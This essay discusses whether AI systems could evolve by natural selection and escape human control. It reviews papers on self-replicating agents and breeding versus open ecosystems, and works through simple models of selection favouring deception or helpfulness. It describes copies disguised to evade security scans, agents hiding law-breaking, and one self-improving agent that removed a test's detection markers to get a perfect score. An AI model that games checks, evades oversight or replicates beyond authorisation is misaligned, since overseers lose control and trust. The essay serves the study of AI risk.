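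Evolution requires variation as well as copying, but computers copy files almost perfectly. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation inside a "box" that runs, trains and samples from it, much as a cell supplies the machinery that a virus lacks. But a lineage that starts copying itself perfectly stops evolving, so a population of self-copying agents would need a continuing source of variation, such as agents that rewrite their own instructions or fine-tune their copies.

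*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter requirement. It argues that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human intervention and keep getting better at it. That is too strict a condition for evolving, since wheat evolves even though farmers sow it. It is more reasonable as a condition for evolving beyond human control, because people who run the machinery can switch it off.

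### Breeding and selection in the wild

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will weaken human control even while people are still building the systems. Companies and armed forces will adopt the agents that perform best and remove checks that slow them down. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better and its design will spread. If some developers build considerate agents, less considerate agents from other developers will outcompete them.

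The law-breaking agent outcompetes the honest one only if its faster spread outweighs its losses to enforcement. Suppose it earns its owners enough to spread 10 per cent faster than the honest agent, but the authorities catch and shut down 15 per cent of its copies in each generation. It then multiplies at 1.1 × 0.85 ≈ 0.94 times the honest agent's rate, so its share of the population shrinks. Hendrycks's argument therefore assumes that detection and punishment will stay weak. This may well be true in some markets, but natural selection doesn't guarantee it.

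Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI hasn't reached uncontrolled evolution yet but could soon. Their article *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, distinguishes two scenarios, according to the abstract in The Living Library. In the "breeder" scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control weakens. Selfish replication then reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

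They give several reasons why AI breeding might turn into evolution that humans don't control. Animal breeders selected for traits such as coat colour and milk yield, which didn't help the animals escape, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help AI do so. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* also reports their warning that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

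For example, suppose one in 1,000 copies of a rogue program has a certain disguise, and a security scan deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the disguised ones. After one scan, the disguised copies make up about 5 per cent of the survivors. If the survivors multiply between scans, the disguised copies make up 71 per cent after the second scan and 99 per cent after the third. Only a scan that removed every copy would prevent this, which is why the three researchers want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

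They also argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. If a system does something disastrous in one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what they select, but replies that dog breeders didn't understand genetics either.

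Boudry's main objection is that people choose and design the successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents had offspring only if they did well on tests that researchers had picked. Müller and his colleagues point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, so no single breeder is in charge. Boudry answers that medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. He argues that people with different tastes are still selecting, and might breed AI for different traits, as they did with dogs. Even someone who builds an AI for fraud is choosing a trait they value, so the selection isn't blind.

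This is a strong reply to the claim that AI already evolves as wild animals do, but it is less reassuring about the results. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, and many pugs now struggle to breathe. Boudry also points out that decades of selection for better chess programs haven't made them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so this is weak evidence about agents that can rent servers.

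Both sides agree that self-replicating AI loose on the internet would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it, but they disagree about how near it is. The distinction between breeding and open ecosystems is also vague. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators can't use it until someone sets measurable thresholds for it. One possible measure is the proportion of running copies that no person authorised.

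### Why a lineage might hedge its bets

Three papers from November 2026 put these arguments into mathematical form. They build on a model by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo in which copies of an agent each choose between two actions. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions for all copies. Those that chose it reproduce, and the rest leave no offspring.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the example of an environment that rewards finishing a task in 80 per cent of generations and observing a rule of conduct in the other 20. A copy that always does the task is right 80 per cent of the time. But if every copy does that, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule. Suppose each copy does the task with probability f, and each successful copy has m offspring. The lineage's long-run growth per generation is then

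ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f is 0.8. Each copy is now right only 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but the lineage grows as fast as it can.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same model to examine how quickly behaviour recovers when the environment changes. In the Darwinian version, each individual inherits a fixed f, and the population adapts only as better-suited lineages multiply. This can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. In the Lamarckian version, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the improvement. It is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during life. In the agent-directed version, agents also produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

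If learning works well enough, agent-directed change is the fastest and Darwinian change the slowest. That ranking isn't surprising, since each version adds a way of improving to the slower one before it. Testing more variants always speeds up change, but the benefit levels off on hard problems.

Their more informative result is that if agents judge their variants by the wrong standard, testing more variants brings the population to the wrong behaviour sooner, while the measured score keeps improving. Natural selection can correct this, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual outcomes rather than on the score.

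These proofs cover agents with two options and all-or-nothing reproduction. Brennan and his colleagues note that the best division of copies can change if those conditions change. They also trained small neural networks to see whether experience could shape the choice between task and rule, but they say the results don't show how deployed language models work.

### When selection would favour helping people

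In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao's paper on coevolution tests this idea. Their "aligned" AI systems use some of their resources to serve people, while "self-directed" ones use everything to replicate. Aligned systems seem bound to lose, particularly if everyone benefits from their work, including rival AI lineages that contributed nothing.

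Shared breakdowns can change the outcome. Copies of one model use the same parameters and often the same data centres, so a single fault can stop them all, and people then decide which to restore. Take an invented example. In nine generations out of ten, a self-directed copy leaves two copies and an aligned one leaves one. In the tenth there is a breakdown, and people restore only the aligned copies. If a fraction f of the lineage is aligned, its long-run growth per generation is

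0.9 ln(2 − f) + 0.1 ln f

This is highest when f is 0.2. A completely self-directed lineage dies out at the first breakdown, and a completely aligned one never grows. If people restored every copy regardless of its past behaviour, the best value of f would be 0.

So selection can favour some helpfulness even if no AI system cares about people. Lo and Zhao show that this requires people to identify the helpful systems accurately enough, and the systems to keep needing people for repairs. Selection can undermine both conditions. AI lineages may get better at repairing themselves, and people may leave checking systems to others, since everyone shares the benefit. Heavy penalties for bad behaviour can also give systems more to gain from faking good behaviour than from changing. Even if selection preserves some alignment, it may not be enough to stop the human population from declining.

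Lo and Zhao's model also bears on Boudry's reassurance that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. Parasites need hosts, and in the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves likewise don't drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers fall along with it. Systems that can grow without people don't have this limit, so the comparison with parasites doesn't cover them.

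### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey considers a different outcome, in which people and AI systems evolve together as a single unit. The cells of animals and plants arose in a similar way, from a union of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy. In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that in a union of people and AI, people might provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025).

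Selection can act on human-AI pairs only if the pairs themselves reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes three possibilities. AI systems that never reproduce could still alter the conditions under which people evolve, though this wouldn't create a new unit of selection. AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, as symbiotic species do. Or children could inherit AI systems from their parents, which Rainey proposes would require only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's.

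The third route requires families to keep their AI systems separate, though it doesn't require self-replicating software. At present, a child can use the same AI assistant as everybody else. If a family prospered because of its assistant, its neighbours could switch to it the next month, and the difference between the families would disappear before selection could act on it. Rainey recognises that a new unit would require a stable rule of transmission, perhaps enforced by institutions.

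Rainey thinks businesses might reach this point sooner. If a company stored its routines and accumulated knowledge in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new office and recruit people to work with it, rather like a franchise. Competition could then favour companies whose systems produced successful copies. He warns that people might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

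### How AI evolution would differ from human evolution

AI generations could be much shorter than human ones. Hendrycks imagines AI systems modifying their code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. That rate is possible only for changes that are quick to make and test. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to complete 80 rounds, or roughly four hours each, and a large commercial model takes months to train.

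The sources of variation also differ. Mutations occur whether or not they would help, while developers and language models usually propose a change because it might help. This makes useful variants more common, but the search may miss useful ideas that look pointless, which mutation could still produce.

The difference in inheritance damages step 7 the most. A Spanish speaker's child isn't born speaking Spanish, whereas an exact copy of a model has everything the original learned in training. An exact copy of a human mind would also keep what the original had learned. Suppose engineers made 1,000 electronic copies of one person's mind, let them work for a year, and then replaced the lowest earners with new copies of the highest. The original copies would have had different experiences during the year, and the new ones would inherit the highest earners' memories. This population would evolve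 by passing on what its members had learned, which human genes can't do. So even systems with fully human minds wouldn't evolve as humans do if they were copied and selected in this way.

AI lineages can also exchange traits. People get their genes from two parents, while a developer can train a model on the outputs of several others, or read about a rival's method and use it. If competitors copy one model's unusual skill at law, that skill spreads even if the original model goes out of use. Bacteria exchange genes in a similar way, but a useful human gene spreads only through the descendants of those who carry it.

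Human culture is a closer match. Rainey notes that inventions and customs pass between groups and can change people's living conditions within a few generations. But culture has to work with bodies and brains that change slowly. After some peoples took up dairy farming, the genes that let adults digest milk took thousands of years to become common among them. A developer, by contrast, can alter a model itself to handle a new kind of input.

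### The faults that selection would favour

Many human faults come from selection on creatures that had bodies, mates and children. Liking sugar or feeling sexual jealousy does not help an AI system leave more copies, so an AI population could evolve for a very long time without acquiring either trait.

When people do the selecting, the likely faults are those that raise a score or please a customer. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect such claims. People cheat in tests too, but this fault came from a weakness in the scoring, and a better test would have favoured a different agent.

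Selection in the wild would favour traits that help copies persist, such as taking computing power from other users or hiding from scans. An observer might reasonably call these selfish. Human selfishness has a particular shape, though, which William Hamilton's work in the 1960s helps to explain. Selection favours helping a relative when

r × b > c

where b is the benefit to the relative, c is the cost to the helper, and r measures how closely they are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. For exact copies r is 1, and any help that does more good than harm to the lineage can spread. Evolved AI systems might therefore sacrifice themselves for their copies more readily than people do for brothers and sisters, while showing no concern for anyone else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gave up their own runs to help others, but that isn't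 evidence of this kind of evolution, since nobody has shown that selection among self-copying agents produced the behaviour.

Selection could reproduce at least one human bias. When people repeatedly guess which of two lights will come on, and one comes on 80 per cent of the time, many choose it on about 80 per cent of their guesses. Psychologists usually count this as an error, because always choosing the likelier light would be right more often. But in Brennan and Lo's model, where a shared environment can wipe out a lineage whose members all do the same thing, lineages that guess this way grow fastest. An AI population under that kind of risk could evolve the same habit without learning it from human text. If each copy faced independent risks, selection would favour always choosing the likelier light.
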